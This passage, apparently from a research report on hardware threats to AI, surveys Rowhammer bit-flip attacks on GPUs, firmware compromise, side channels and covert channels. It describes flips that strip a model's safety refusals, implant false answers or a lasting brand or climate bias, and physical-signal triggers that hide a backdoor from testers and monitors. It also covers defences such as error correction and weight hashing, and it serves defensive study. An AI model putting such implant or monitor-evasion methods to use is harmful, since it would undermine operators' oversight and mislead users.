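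Researchers call this effect Rowhammer. The program never touches the row it damages, so the usual memory permissions don't stop it. The problem has grown as manufacturers have packed cells closer together. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the number of reads needed fell from 139,000 in DDR3 memory to 10,000 in the next generation. Manufacturers responded with circuits that look for heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early. These circuits can track only a limited number of rows, and attackers have repeatedly found ways to overload them.

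Only some memory cells are weak enough to flip, so an attacker has to find them first and then get the victim's data stored in them.

### What one wrong bit does to a weight

The damage depends on which bit flips. Many language models store each weight in a 16-bit format called half precision, with one bit for the sign s, five for an exponent e that sets the rough size, and ten for the digits m. For ordinary values, the weight equals

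(−1)ˢ × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

*PRISONBREAK* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) uses a weight of −0.1094 as an example. It has s = 1, e = 11 and m = 768, which gives −1.75 × 2⁻⁴. The table shows the effect of flipping one of its bits.

| Flipped bit | Sign | Exponent | Digits | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 01011 | 1100000000 | −0.1094 |
| Third digit bit | 1 | 01011 | 1110000000 | −0.1172 |
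| Sign | 0 | 01011 | 1100000000 | 0.1094 |
| Second exponent bit | 1 | 00011 | 1100000000 | −0.0004 |
| Top exponent bit | 1 | 11011 | 1100000000 | −7,168 |

Flipping the top exponent bit adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 65,536. In a neuron's sum, one weight of −7,168 outweighs thousands of others that are smaller than 1. The distorted sum feeds into every later layer.

Bit flips have different effects in other number formats. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) point out in *TFL* that a weight stored as an 8-bit whole number always stays between −128 and 127, so an attacker usually has to flip more bits. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a longer exponent, flipping the top exponent bit can produce an infinite value and make the program fail.

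### From one damaged model to the whole machine

GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, at the University of Toronto, attacked an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. They found eight bit flips across four of the memory's banks, the sections that hold its rows. A single flip in a top exponent bit cut the accuracy of each of five image classifiers by 56% to 80%. This was the demonstration Osborne described, in which accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1%.

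The attacker needed no special privileges but had to run a program on the same card as the victim. Cloud operators sometimes let customers take turns on one card while their data stays in its memory. The experiment also assumed that the owner had switched off error correction, which repairs small memory faults.

A larger group at Toronto then used bit flips to take over the machine. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) target the page table, a list in the card's memory that records which parts of the memory each program may use. A flipped bit in one entry can redirect the attacker's program to another page table. By editing that table, the program gains access to everything in the card's memory, including other users' data.

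With this access, Lin and colleagues stole secret keys from an Nvidia cryptography library and read the weights of a language model. They also changed one branch instruction in cuBLAS, Nvidia's matrix arithmetic library, which cut models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero without altering a weight. They then used the card to corrupt data that its driver trusted and gained full control of the host computer. This worked even with the host's IOMMU, which limits the parts of memory a device can reach, switched on.

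GPUBreach matters more for steering a model than its own experiments suggest. An attacker who relies on Rowhammer for every change can alter only a few weak memory cells. With GPUBreach, the attacker would need Rowhammer only to gain write access to all of the card's memory, and could then replace as many weights as they liked.

Lin and colleagues reported the attack to Nvidia in November 2025. Nvidia replied that it might update its security notice, and Google paid the researchers a $600 bounty.

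### How GPUThor got past error correction

Nvidia's main advice against Rowhammer is to switch on error correction. For every 16 bytes of data, the A6000 appears to store one extra byte calculated from them. If one bit flips, the hardware uses the extra byte to find and repair it. If two flip, the hardware detects the error but can't repair it. Three flips can look like a single flip somewhere else, in which case the hardware changes a correct bit and passes on the wrong data without a warning.

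With only a handful of flips on a whole card, two would almost never fall within the same 16 bytes. The attack in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) removed that protection by producing far more flips. It accesses the rows next to the target much more often than its decoy rows. With error correction off, it produced between about 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. In the banks it targeted, 387 pairs of flips and two sets of three each fell within the same 16 bytes. One card, the A5000, accounted for 306 of the pairs and both sets of three.

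The researchers could test error correction only on their own A6000, because the company that rented them the other three cards gave no option to switch it on. On the A6000, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each error stopped every program on the card until a reset, which can take a cloud operator about 20 minutes.

They also took control of the host computer with error correction on. After about four days of preparation, the attack on the card's memory took less than two minutes. In one version, the card passed on a wrong value without detecting the error, and the attack worked even with the IOMMU on. The other version used errors that the card had detected but not yet acted on. The card keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after such an error, and the attack needed less than 1 millisecond. That version worked only with the IOMMU off.

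Neither version changed a model's answers, but someone with full control of the host can replace the model. Lin and colleagues reported the work to Nvidia in April 2026 and, at its request, kept it secret until August 25, when Nvidia planned to publish a security notice.

### Which cards resisted

| Card | Memory | Flips per gigabyte, error correction off |
|---|---|---|
| A4000 | GDDR6 | 72,768 |
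| A4500 | GDDR6 | 75,024 |
| A6000 | GDDR6 | 114,488 |
| A5000 | GDDR6 | 377,552 |
| A10, L4, L40, RTX 3080 Mobile and workstation cards of the later Ada generation | GDDR6 | None |
| RTX 4090 | GDDR6X | None |
| A30 | HBM2 | None |

The A10 belongs to the same chip generation as the four vulnerable cards, so a card's generation alone doesn't show whether it is safe. Lin and colleagues suggest that the resistant cards may use different built-in protection, which a more sophisticated attack might defeat, or may not be vulnerable at all.

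The most important open question is whether Rowhammer works on the chips that run large language models in data centres. Chips such as the A100 and H100 use HBM, which stacks layers of memory on top of one another. According to the GPUBreach paper, nobody had demonstrated Rowhammer on server GPUs with this memory. However, researchers using special equipment have produced bit flips in HBM2 chips after about 20,000 reads, and Nvidia's security notice suggests that its Hopper and Blackwell generations, which include its recent data-centre chips, may be affected. The A100 and later server chips can confine an uncorrectable error to the program where it occurs, which helps against crashes but not against errors that the hardware fails to detect.

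### Breaking a model is easier than choosing its answers

A single bit flip can ruin a large language model. When Guo and colleagues repeated an earlier attack called SBFA, one flip reduced Llama-3.1-8B's scores on three tests to zero. An attacker may not need the victim's weights to do this kind of damage. In *Invisible Hands*, Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025) chose which bits to flip by studying a public model with the same architecture, and tested the method on six open models. But a user would quickly notice a chatbot that produced nonsense, and the operator could reload the model.

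Removing a safeguard takes more flips and leaves the model useful. With 5 to 25 flips, Coalson and colleagues made ten language models comply with 80% to 98% of the harmful requests in a standard test. They then ran the attack on an A6000 with error correction off, where five models complied with 69% to 91% of the requests. Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by about 3 points on average. The card had ten usable weak cells, and the attack used only two because the researchers could make the card unload and reload the model so that different weights landed on the same cell.

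Knowing the exact model matters more for changing its behavior in a specific way than for simply damaging it. Bits that Coalson and colleagues chose on one model still worked about 70% of the time on another that differed only in its last stage of training. The rate fell to about 20% when the two models had the same architecture but different early training.

Guo and colleagues wanted something more specific, which was to make a model give false answers of their choice to two questions. They asked which mountain is the highest and who was the first president of the United States, and aimed for answers such as "Mount Chimborazo" and "John Adams". To choose the bits, they first estimate each possible flip's effect as

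|∂L/∂w| × |Δw|

Here L is a loss that falls as the false answer becomes more likely, ∂L/∂w is how strongly L responds to the weight w, and Δw is how much the flip would change w. The search tests the 100 most promising flips and keeps the one that best promotes the false answers while doing little harm to performance on an unrelated test. It then repeats on the altered model, for up to 50 flips.

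The attack needed 3 or 4 bit flips on Qwen3-8B, 7 on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and 13 or 14 on Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the number format. All the flips were in the final layer. False answers were much easier to produce if the model already gave them a small probability. Making Qwen answer with the unrelated names "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon" took 32 flips. The altered model scored 52% on a reading test, compared with 76% after the attack with more plausible false answers.

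Guo and colleagues describe the damage to other answers as minor or almost nonexistent, but their own results suggest more damage on factual questions. On a trivia test with 8-bit weights, Llama scored 36% after their attack and 61% after 50 flips chosen by Coalson and colleagues' method. Qwen scored 48% and 68%, respectively. The original models presumably scored at least as high as they did after Coalson and colleagues' flips, so Guo and colleagues' attack probably lowered the scores by about 20 points or more. An operator who regularly ran such a test would notice the drop.

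The researchers used ordinary data-centre GPUs to choose which bits to flip, then induced flips on a desktop computer with DDR3 memory, where they found about 5.5 million weak cells. The computer had 8 gigabytes of memory across two modules, while an 8-billion-weight model needs about 16 gigabytes at half precision. The test therefore seems to show that the required flips are possible on old memory, but not that someone could carry out the whole attack on a working chatbot, and it provides little evidence about GPUs.

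### A lasting preference from twelve bits

The false answers are fixed responses triggered by the question itself. *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a method, CogBias, that aims to make a model favour one side of a subject however the user raises it. In one scenario, the attack aims to make the model praise Coca-Cola and disparage Pepsi. In the other, it aims to make the model express doubt about climate change.

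For a question that compares the two brands, the method scores an answer y as

d = Φ(y, Coca-Cola) − Φ(y, Pepsi)

where Φ is a small language model's rating of how favourably the answer treats a brand, from −1 to 1. The search looks for flips that raise d. It also penalises answers that vary from one attempt to the next or depend on the wording of the question, changes to answers on unrelated subjects, and large changes to the weights.

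Twelve flips were enough on Llama-3.2-3B. The table shows how often the altered models' ratings moved in the intended direction by more than 0.2. Even without an attack, chance variation produced a shift that large in 9% to 15% of cases.

| Model | Favours Coca-Cola over Pepsi | Doubts climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.6% | 80.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 71.8% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 62.8% | 59.0% |

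The altered Llama's output described Coca-Cola as "a fantastic and delicious soda" and included the claim that Pepsi had no relevant environmental strategies, although the original model had listed several for both companies. Its general test scores barely changed, and its ratings of 14 other brands shifted by only 0.021 on average. The bias toward Coca-Cola persisted when the researchers reworded the questions.

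These side effects look much smaller than those of the false-answer attack, but the success rates deserve some caution. The final test used only 78 prompts per scenario. The rating models that guided the search also appear to have scored the results, so some of the flips may have exploited quirks in those models. The example answers still show a real preference, which the car with the sticker lacked. That preference has no purpose beyond its one subject, so it falls short of a hidden goal.

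| Attack | Effect on the model | Flips | Where the flips happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | Accuracy collapses | 1 | An A6000's memory |
| PrisonBreak | Complies with harmful requests | 19–25 | An A6000's memory |
| TFL | Gives chosen false answers to two questions | 3–14 | DDR3 memory in a desktop computer |
| CogBias | Favours one side of a subject | 12 on Llama-3.2-3B | Software only |

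CogBias would be considerably harder to carry out on real memory. Even on the A5000, the most vulnerable card in the GPUThor tests, only about one bit in 23,000 was weak, so twelve bits chosen without regard to the memory would almost certainly not all fall on weak cells. An attacker could search only among the bits that will flip, as Coalson and colleagues did, but creating the leaning might then take more flips or do more damage. It looks easier to use Rowhammer to gain control of the card, as in GPUBreach, and then write the twelve changes directly. Yan and colleagues did not try either approach.

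### Writing to memory without flipping cells

Some components, including the driver, the operating system and some firmware, can write to a model's memory as part of their normal work. An intruder who controls one of them can change the model without exploiting weak memory cells.

Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) demonstrates such a compromise. The company produced the demonstration with Nvidia and published it on October 29. Eclypsium sells products that check firmware and hardware, so it has a commercial interest in the danger it describes. It shared the research with CNN, which reported it the same day in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026).

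The Taiwanese news report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) describes two examples. In one, researchers remotely changed a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In the other, a tampered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium said that such an attack could take less than a minute and that users would notice nothing. Two independent hardware-security experts endorsed the findings, and the company briefed the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

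Nvidia's spokesperson replied that the industry already knew about these scenarios and that strong protections on memory access block this route. Eclypsium said the problem also applied to hardware and code other than Nvidia's.

The two positions are compatible. The company's report says a "sufficiently privileged component" can change a loaded model, according to International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026). The demonstration therefore shows what an intruder could do with such privileges, while Nvidia's reply concerns how hard they are to get. Geller's *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (2026) goes further and says that compromising any one component could let attackers change weights. That seems too broad, since many parts of a server have no access to the model's memory.

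The two examples also differ from the usual backdoor. A higher estimate for one political event could come from a leaning or from a fixed response to one question, and it would take many differently worded questions to tell the two apart.

### Firmware that survives a reinstallation

A change to weights in memory disappears when the operator reloads the model from a clean file. Firmware has its own storage on the device, so an intruder who alters it could change the model again after every restart.

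One attractive target is the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on a server's main board that lets administrators manage the machine remotely. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* explains that the controller can reconfigure the server and install firmware updates even when the server is off. Nvidia's security researchers examined controller firmware used in data centres, found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working attacks. They warn that a compromised controller can give an intruder lasting, hard-to-detect access to a whole fleet of machines.

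Reinstalling the operating system doesn't remove such an intruder, because the controller runs its own software. In 2019, Eclypsium described attacks it called Cloudborne, in which a customer rents a server and leaves malicious code in its controller. The code stays there after the cloud company wipes the server and rents it to someone else. This matters especially for AI because companies often rent GPU servers for short periods.

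Attackers have also used such flaws outside the laboratory. Cyber Security News reports that in June 2025 CISA added a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, a widely used make of controller, to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. The flaw, reportedly the first of its kind on the list, let an attacker bypass the login remotely.

An attacker who has taken over the server's controller must take further steps to reach the model. Some recent Nvidia systems have a second controller for the board that holds the GPUs. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) records a flaw in early versions of the GB200, GB300 and B300 systems that let someone with administrator rights on the server's controller gain them on the GPU board's controller too. The entry lists data tampering as a possible result but records no case of anyone using the flaw to change a model's weights.

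An intruder could also use the server's controller to install altered start-up firmware, which runs before the operating system and could weaken its protections. That would give them a way into the host's memory, though finding the right weights there or on the GPU would take more work. The controller flaws are evidence that an intruder could realistically keep long-term access to a server, but not that anyone has used such access to steer a model.

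### What error correction can and can't do

Error correction is still worth switching on. It stopped every GPU attack before GPUThor, and it makes the remaining attacks slower and more likely to crash the card. On GDDR6 cards it uses about 6% of the memory and slows programs by up to 10%. GPUBreach reports that two cloud companies left it off by default.

The card also counts the errors it repairs, so an administrator could treat a sudden rise as a sign of an attack. But Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and an unnoticed triple flip doesn't trigger the card's other alarm, which retires damaged rows. They recommend stronger error correction, or memory that counts how often each row is used and refreshes neighbouring rows before their bits flip.

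None of this helps against firmware, because when a privileged program writes a new value to memory in the normal way, the hardware calculates a matching check byte, so there is no error to correct.

### Checking the weights again after loading

An operator could record a hash of the weights just after loading them and recalculate it at intervals. The hash has to cover the copy in memory, not the file, because serving software may convert or rearrange the weights while loading them. This check would catch a single flipped bit. Yan and colleagues' changes were almost invisible in the overall statistics of the weights but would still have changed the hash.

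The overhead of hashing the weights looks manageable. Most language models read nearly all their weights to generate each token, so reading them once more for a hash adds about as much memory traffic as one extra generation step. A check every minute would add little load to a busy server, though it may be harder to run on small devices.

An attack could still succeed between two checks, and an attacker who can write freely to memory could restore the original weights before the next check. The GPUBreach attack on the arithmetic library would also go undetected because it changed code, not the weights, so the operator would have to hash the code as well. The model's working memory is harder to check because it holds the current conversation and changes with every word, so there is no fixed value to compare it with.

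A program on the host can check the weights for changes made by Rowhammer, but an intruder in the driver or firmware might show it a clean copy while the GPU uses an altered one. Sending the same questions to the model on a separate machine and comparing the answers would avoid this problem. The comparison would probably reveal CogBias if some of the questions were about soft drinks.

A less demanding defense is to force every weight back into its layer's original range, which undoes the huge values that exponent flips create. Coalson and colleagues found that this cut their attack's average success rate on three models from 87% to 10%, but an attacker who planned for it still succeeded 70% of the time. It would probably not stop the false-answer attack at all, because Guo and colleagues choose only flips that keep each weight within its layer's range.

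### Keeping other programs away from the model

Rowhammer requires the attacker to run a program on the card, so the simplest protection is not to share the card. A company that rents a whole server and runs only its own software on it avoids the shared setting that GPUHammer and PrisonBreak relied on. Operators share cards to keep them busy, so not sharing them costs money.

Giving each user a separate machine doesn't remove the danger completely, because GPUBreach and GPUThor can also start from a single untrusted program, such as a tool that an employee downloads. GPUBreach also gets past the IOMMU, so an operator can't assume that a GPU running untrusted code is isolated from the host.

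To protect against firmware attacks, isolation has to extend to the network that administrators use. Keeping management controllers off the public internet and limiting who can log in to them would block many remote attacks, but it would not remove code that a previous tenant left behind. The operator therefore also has to check the firmware between customers. Eclypsium's *Technical Blueprint* (2026) advertises a service that compares firmware with more than 15 million known good versions. This can detect changes to a known file, provided the device returns its real firmware. Signed start-up and memory encryption are meant to make it harder for an intruder to fake the device's response or change its memory.

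## Side channels and other physical effects outside the digital design

Signed firmware and encrypted memory protect a server's code and data, but its chips still draw current, heat up and emit radio waves as they work. A chip's logical description lists its gates, their connections and the value each should hold in each clock cycle. It omits how long a gate takes to switch, how much power it draws and how strongly it disturbs nearby wires. These physical effects can leak information, and some can change the chip's results, as Rowhammer does in memory.

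An accelerator running a model with weights θ on an input x therefore has two outputs. The user receives the answer, f(x, θ; h). Someone close enough to take measurements can also record

t = g(x, θ; h) + noise

where t is a trace, a record of the chip's power use, radiation or timing during the calculation. Since t depends on both x and θ, it can reveal the user's input or the model's weights. A route by which information escapes like this is a side channel. Lee and colleagues point out that designers can't simply remove side channels, because they come from the way circuits work and not from a mistake in the design.

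### How power use reveals a weight

A chip uses extra power when its stored bits change. If a register (a tiny store) starts at zero, loading a number with four 1s in binary takes slightly more power than loading one with two. An attacker who knows the inputs can use this to test guesses about a weight. They multiply each guess by each input, count the 1s in the products, and check which guess gives counts that rise and fall with the measured power.

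Suppose the secret weight is 5 and the attacker has narrowed it down to 3, 5 or 7. They feed in five known inputs and measure the power the chip uses to store the product of each input and the weight. The power figures below are invented.

| Input | Measured power | 1s in product if weight is 3 | If weight is 5 | If weight is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 13.8 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
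| 5 | 13.2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 12.9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 14.1 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Correlation with power | | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

The last row gives the correlation

ρ = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² · Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

where hᵢ is the predicted number of 1s for input i, pᵢ is the measured power, and h̄ and p̄ are their averages. The correlation is 1 when the two rise and fall exactly together and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The correct weight gives by far the best match.

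Once the attacker knows the first weight, they can predict the running total after the next multiplication and test guesses for the second weight, so they never have to guess all the weights at once. Real traces contain much more noise from the rest of the chip, though, and a correlation half as strong takes about four times as many traces to detect.

### Weights recovered from real chips

Small, slow chips leak the most. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered all 32 bits of one weight from a microcontroller, the kind of simple processor found in household devices. They first recorded 50,000 traces with known weights to learn what each kind of product looks like, rather than assuming that power rises with the number of 1s. They then compared the victim's traces with those patterns, and with 171 traces the attack found the exact weight 99% of the time. The conditions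 were favourable, because they practised on the same board they attacked and chose a weight in the first layer, where the attacker controls the input.

Attacks on accelerators take more measurements. *MaskedNet* (2019) describes an attack on an FPGA running a simple neural network. The correct guess for a few bits of the weights stood out after 45,000 measurements. GPUs are harder to attack because they do many multiplications at once. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), the BarraCUDA attack recovered weights from a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and cameras, but it needed about 15 million traces, recorded over 10 days.

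In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) cut this number sharply. They attacked a newer Jetson's Tensor Cores, the circuits that recent Nvidia GPUs use for matrix multiplication. These circuits multiply the same weight by several inputs at once, so the researchers predicted the combined power use of all those multiplications instead of just one. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small image network, usually with 100,000 to 300,000 traces. When they also combined data from several moments in which the chip used the same weight, they recovered one weight with only about 10,000 traces.

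That attack relied on setting three of every four inputs to zero, so that only one weight at a time affected each result. An attacker can't do this to a language model, because its first step turns each token into a fixed list of numbers. Horvath and colleagues looked for leakage from Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, running on an RTX 4090 graphics card. They put an antenna 100 centimetres away, behind glass, and assumed that the attacker already knew seven neighbouring weights in each of three matrices. After 2 million traces, the correct value of the eighth weight ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third, among 5,106 candidates. Some information clearly reaches the antenna, but the researchers say that exploiting it is "not yet practical".

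A language model has billions of weights, while an encryption key has a few hundred bits. Lee and colleagues therefore expect attackers to target a model's architecture more often than its exact weights. None of these experiments came close to copying a whole language model.

### What leaks about a conversation

An attacker can learn something damaging from a conversation without recovering an exact copy of it. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) held a small probe against the underside of a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, while it ran Llama 3.2 1B. They recorded the final step of each token's calculation, when the processor compares the model's internal state with every token in its vocabulary.

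From that radiation, they identified with 97.2% accuracy which of 50 medical and private words the model had just produced. For words they had not used in training, the correct token was among the top 100 of 128,256 candidates in 67% of cases. They also reconstructed prompts and got the sensitive word exactly right in 88.7% of them.

The prompt result is limited because every prompt asked the model to say "hello" followed by one word, so recovering the answer revealed most of the prompt. The researchers also fixed the processor's speed and used an electrical signal to mark the right moment in each trace. Their method would need more work before it could recover an ordinary conversation.

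In data centres, an attacker may be able to measure power without touching the machine. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, studied models that compress the conversation into a fixed-size summary and update it with every token. The summary influences which parts of the model handle later text, and so how long the GPU works on it. On an Nvidia A100, the researchers used an ordinary account with no access to the victim's data to read the card's total power every 20 milliseconds while the model processed harmless public text.

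An attacker using the account could estimate the age of the person behind the earlier conversation with an average error of 7.8 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median. Direct access to the internal values behind the signal gave an error of 7.6 years, so relying on the power measurement lost little accuracy. But the attack took more than five minutes per person, needed repeated requests and reference sessions, and was tested on 60 invented people. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues ran one step of the model on an FPGA and measured its power directly. They identified a private condition for at least 50 of 64 people and a secret word for at least 48. Each had four possible answers, so guessing would get about 16 right. The circuit ran at 10 megahertz and repeated each calculation many times, which made it far easier to read than a commercial accelerator.

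### Leaks between customers on one machine

Cloud companies can divide a large Nvidia GPU into partitions with separate processors and memory. Nvidia presents this division as protection against one customer spying on another through shared caches, the small fast memories that hold recently used data. *Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues, shows that information can still leak between partitions on an H100. Each time a program in one partition starts a new piece of GPU work, the card briefly enforces the order of memory operations, which slightly slows certain reads in the other partitions.

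A program that times its own reads can therefore detect the timing of its neighbour's work. Gu and colleagues identified which of 20 language models the neighbour was running with an accuracy score of about 94%. For GPT-Neo 1.3B, they also worked out the exact length of answers between 30 and 100 tokens 97.4% of the time. Recovering the length required the neighbour to process one request at a time, because processing several together makes their individual lengths hard to separate. The attack on language models also worked on an H200 but not on the older A100 or A30, where starting new work doesn't cause the delay.

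Local models on ordinary processors also leak information through caches. Before a model can process a token, it looks up that token's numbers in a large table, and the cache records which part of the table it used. *I Know What You Said* (USENIX Security, 2025) infers both the user's text and the model's from these lookups. *Spill The Beans* (Alhalawani et al., 2025) uses a similar method to detect generated tokens and reports recovering up to 40% of English text. Both attacks need a malicious program on the same machine.

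Language-model services also save work by keeping the intermediate results of recent prompts. If a new prompt begins with the same words as an old one, the service reuses those results and the answer starts sooner. An attacker can send guesses and time the replies to find out whether another user's prompt started the same way (Doudali, 2026). *I Know What You Asked* extends this attack to extract other users' prompts token by token.

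Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) found that some GPUs leaked data because they didn't clear a small working memory between programs. On an AMD card running a model with 7 billion weights, another program could collect about 181 megabytes of leftover data per question, enough to reconstruct the answer with high precision.

An eavesdropper on the network needs no access to the machine. Encryption hides the contents of a packet but not its size. *NetEcho* (2025) explains that when a service sends each token in its own packet, subtracting the fixed overhead from the packet's size gives the token's length. *Whisper Leak* (2025) uses packet sizes and timing to recognise the topic of a prompt.

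A newer danger comes from chips assembled from chiplets, smaller pieces of silicon that different companies may have made. Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* that a malicious chiplet could infer its neighbours' memory use from delays on their shared connections, without making any unauthorised requests. They note that the transfers in language-model inference follow very predictable patterns, which would help the attacker, but they give no measurements on such a system.

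### How a leak helps someone plan an implant

An attacker needs a copy of the model's weights to prepare the traffic-sign trojan and many of the bit-flip attacks. If the weights are secret, one possible way to get them is through a side channel, which lets the attacker read the model without changing it.

The attacker may need much less than the whole model. Horvath and colleagues point out that many companies adapt an open model by adding a small set of weights, so only those weights are secret. It may even be enough to identify the open model the company started from and download it, since the bit flips that Coalson and colleagues chose often carried over between closely related models. Gu and colleagues' attack, which identifies the running model without recovering its weights, could therefore be more useful for planning an implant than slowly recovering individual weights.

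For a secret model trained from scratch, the side-channel measurements made so far would give an attacker very little of what they need. Stealing the model file from a server would probably be easier than measuring billions of weights.

### Using interference to change an answer

Physical effects can also disturb a calculation. If a clock tick arrives too early, a circuit may store a result before its gates have finished switching. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on an FPGA accelerator in which glitches in about 0.1% of clock ticks significantly reduced a model's accuracy, even though the attacker knew nothing about the model. On a cloud FPGA shared by several customers, one customer's malicious circuit can cause errors in another's by disturbing the power supply. These attacks made a model less reliable but didn't let the attacker choose its output. Because neural networks tolerate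 small random errors well, an attacker who wants a particular result has to pick the errors carefully.

*GhostWriter* (Das and Vijayakumar, 2025) presents competition for a GPU's cache as a way to "steal and steer" language models that several customers share. The stealing is consistent with the other cache attacks, but the steering is harder to explain, because a correctly working cache returns the right number even when another program has slowed it down.

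Delays could still affect an answer through software that reacts to them. A busy server might group requests into different batches, which changes the rounding. It might also cut off a slow request or send it to another model. The attacker would have only crude control over an ordinary model this way, since rounding rarely changes its choice of token. An attacker who had also altered the model, for instance so that it gives two tokens nearly equal scores, could have more control. Cache competition would then trigger a backdoor already in the weights.

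### Trojans that send and receive physical signals

A hardware trojan that finds a secret, such as an encryption key, has to get it out of the chip. It could write the secret into network traffic, but a monitor might notice. It could also signal by changing something that isn't normally treated as an output, such as the chip's power use. For example, the trojan could switch on a few extra gates to send a 1 and leave them off to send a 0. This would change the power use very slightly, and a receiver who knew the timing could read the message.

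The signal can be much weaker than the noise around it. If each measurement contains a signal of size a and random noise of size σ, averaging N measurements gives a signal-to-noise ratio of

(a/σ) · √N

If a signal is one thousandth the size of the noise, averaging 25 million measurements raises the signal-to-noise ratio to 5, which is enough to tell a 1 from a 0 reliably. On a chip running at a billion clock cycles per second, with one independent measurement per cycle, that takes a fortieth of a second per bit. If the trojan also varies the signal according to a secret code, anyone without the code sees only ordinary noise.

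Gu and colleagues measured the speed of a similar channel on an H100. A program in one partition sent a 1 by repeatedly starting new work and a 0 by staying idle, while a program in another partition timed its own memory reads. The channel carried up to 1,570 bits per second. At that speed, short messages and keys are practical to send, with a 256-bit encryption key taking less than a fifth of a second, but a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights would take more than 22 years.

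Signals can also travel inward. A circuit whose speed depends on temperature or supply voltage can work as a sensor, and a program elsewhere on the machine could signal to it by alternating heavy and light work. This would give a backdoor a trigger that never appears in the model's input, so a tester who tried every possible prompt could still miss it. It might also provide the hidden programming channel that Warnecke and colleagues described but did not build. A list of 30 replacement weights, with 8 bits for each value and 32 for each address, comes to 1,200 bits, which the channel on the H100 could carry in under a second. However, that channel linked two cooperating programs, and linking a program to a trojan would be a further step.

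Network monitoring inspects packets, so it misses signals carried by changes in power or delay. The receiver may be an antenna, a power meter or another customer's program. If that program later sends the secret over the internet, the traffic comes from the other customer's account and looks unrelated to the victim. Defenders can also use power and radiation measurements to search for a trojan.

### Circuits that used effects nobody planned

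Behaviour that depends on one particular piece of hardware can arise without an attacker. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex gave the best-known example in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996). He wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kilohertz electrical tone from a 10 kilohertz one. He had a computer generate random configurations for a 10 by 10 block of cells on an FPGA instead of designing the circuit himself.

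The computer loaded each configuration onto the real chip and scored how well its output separated the two tones. It kept the best configurations, mixed them, made small random changes and repeated this for several thousand generations. The final circuit separated the tones almost perfectly, even though Thompson gave it no clock or timing components and its gates switched many thousands of times faster than the tones changed.

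Thompson then tested which cells mattered by holding each one in turn at a constant value. Some cells had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet holding them constant made the circuit work less well. They probably acted through the power supply or electrical interference with nearby cells. The circuit also worked less well when Thompson loaded the same configuration into a different part of the chip, because the cells there had slightly different physical properties.

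Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and Its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002) describes a search for a circuit that would produce a regular oscillation, using a board of transistors joined by programmable switches. Some of the successful circuits amplified radio waves from nearby computers instead of generating an oscillation themselves, with the metal tracks on the board serving as an antenna. Nobody had given the circuits a radio input, and they would have failed in a room without the computers.

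In both experiments, a correct circuit diagram would not have explained what the circuit did, and a logic simulator would not have reproduced it. That supports the worry about effects outside the digital design. But the search rewarded any physical effect that raised the score, while engineers design accelerators to suppress such effects. An accelerator's clock gives signals time to settle, and design tools check the timing of every path. An ordinary chip is therefore very unlikely to develop such behaviour by accident. The experiments are better evidence that someone could deliberately build a circuit whose important connections don't appear in its logic.

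Some experimental accelerators deliberately use analogue effects to compute. In in-memory computing, for example, electrical currents in the memory cells do the multiplying and adding, and a converter turns the result into digits. Lee and colleagues report that neural networks trained on power measurements recovered the output of a commercial converter with over 99% accuracy for each of its 12 bits. Other researchers worked out a model's architecture from laser images of an in-memory accelerator. Both results show information leaking from the hardware, and an attacker who wanted to change the chip's answers would need a different method.

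### Shielding, noise and fixed timing

A metal enclosure is the most direct protection against a distant antenna. Horvath and colleagues expect it to solve that problem without any change to the chip, but it does little against someone who can open the case and place a probe on the processor. The enclosure also has to let out heat, and an attacker could still use the power cable. Knechtel and colleagues suggest building shields into the metal layers of stacked chips, where they would be much harder to remove.

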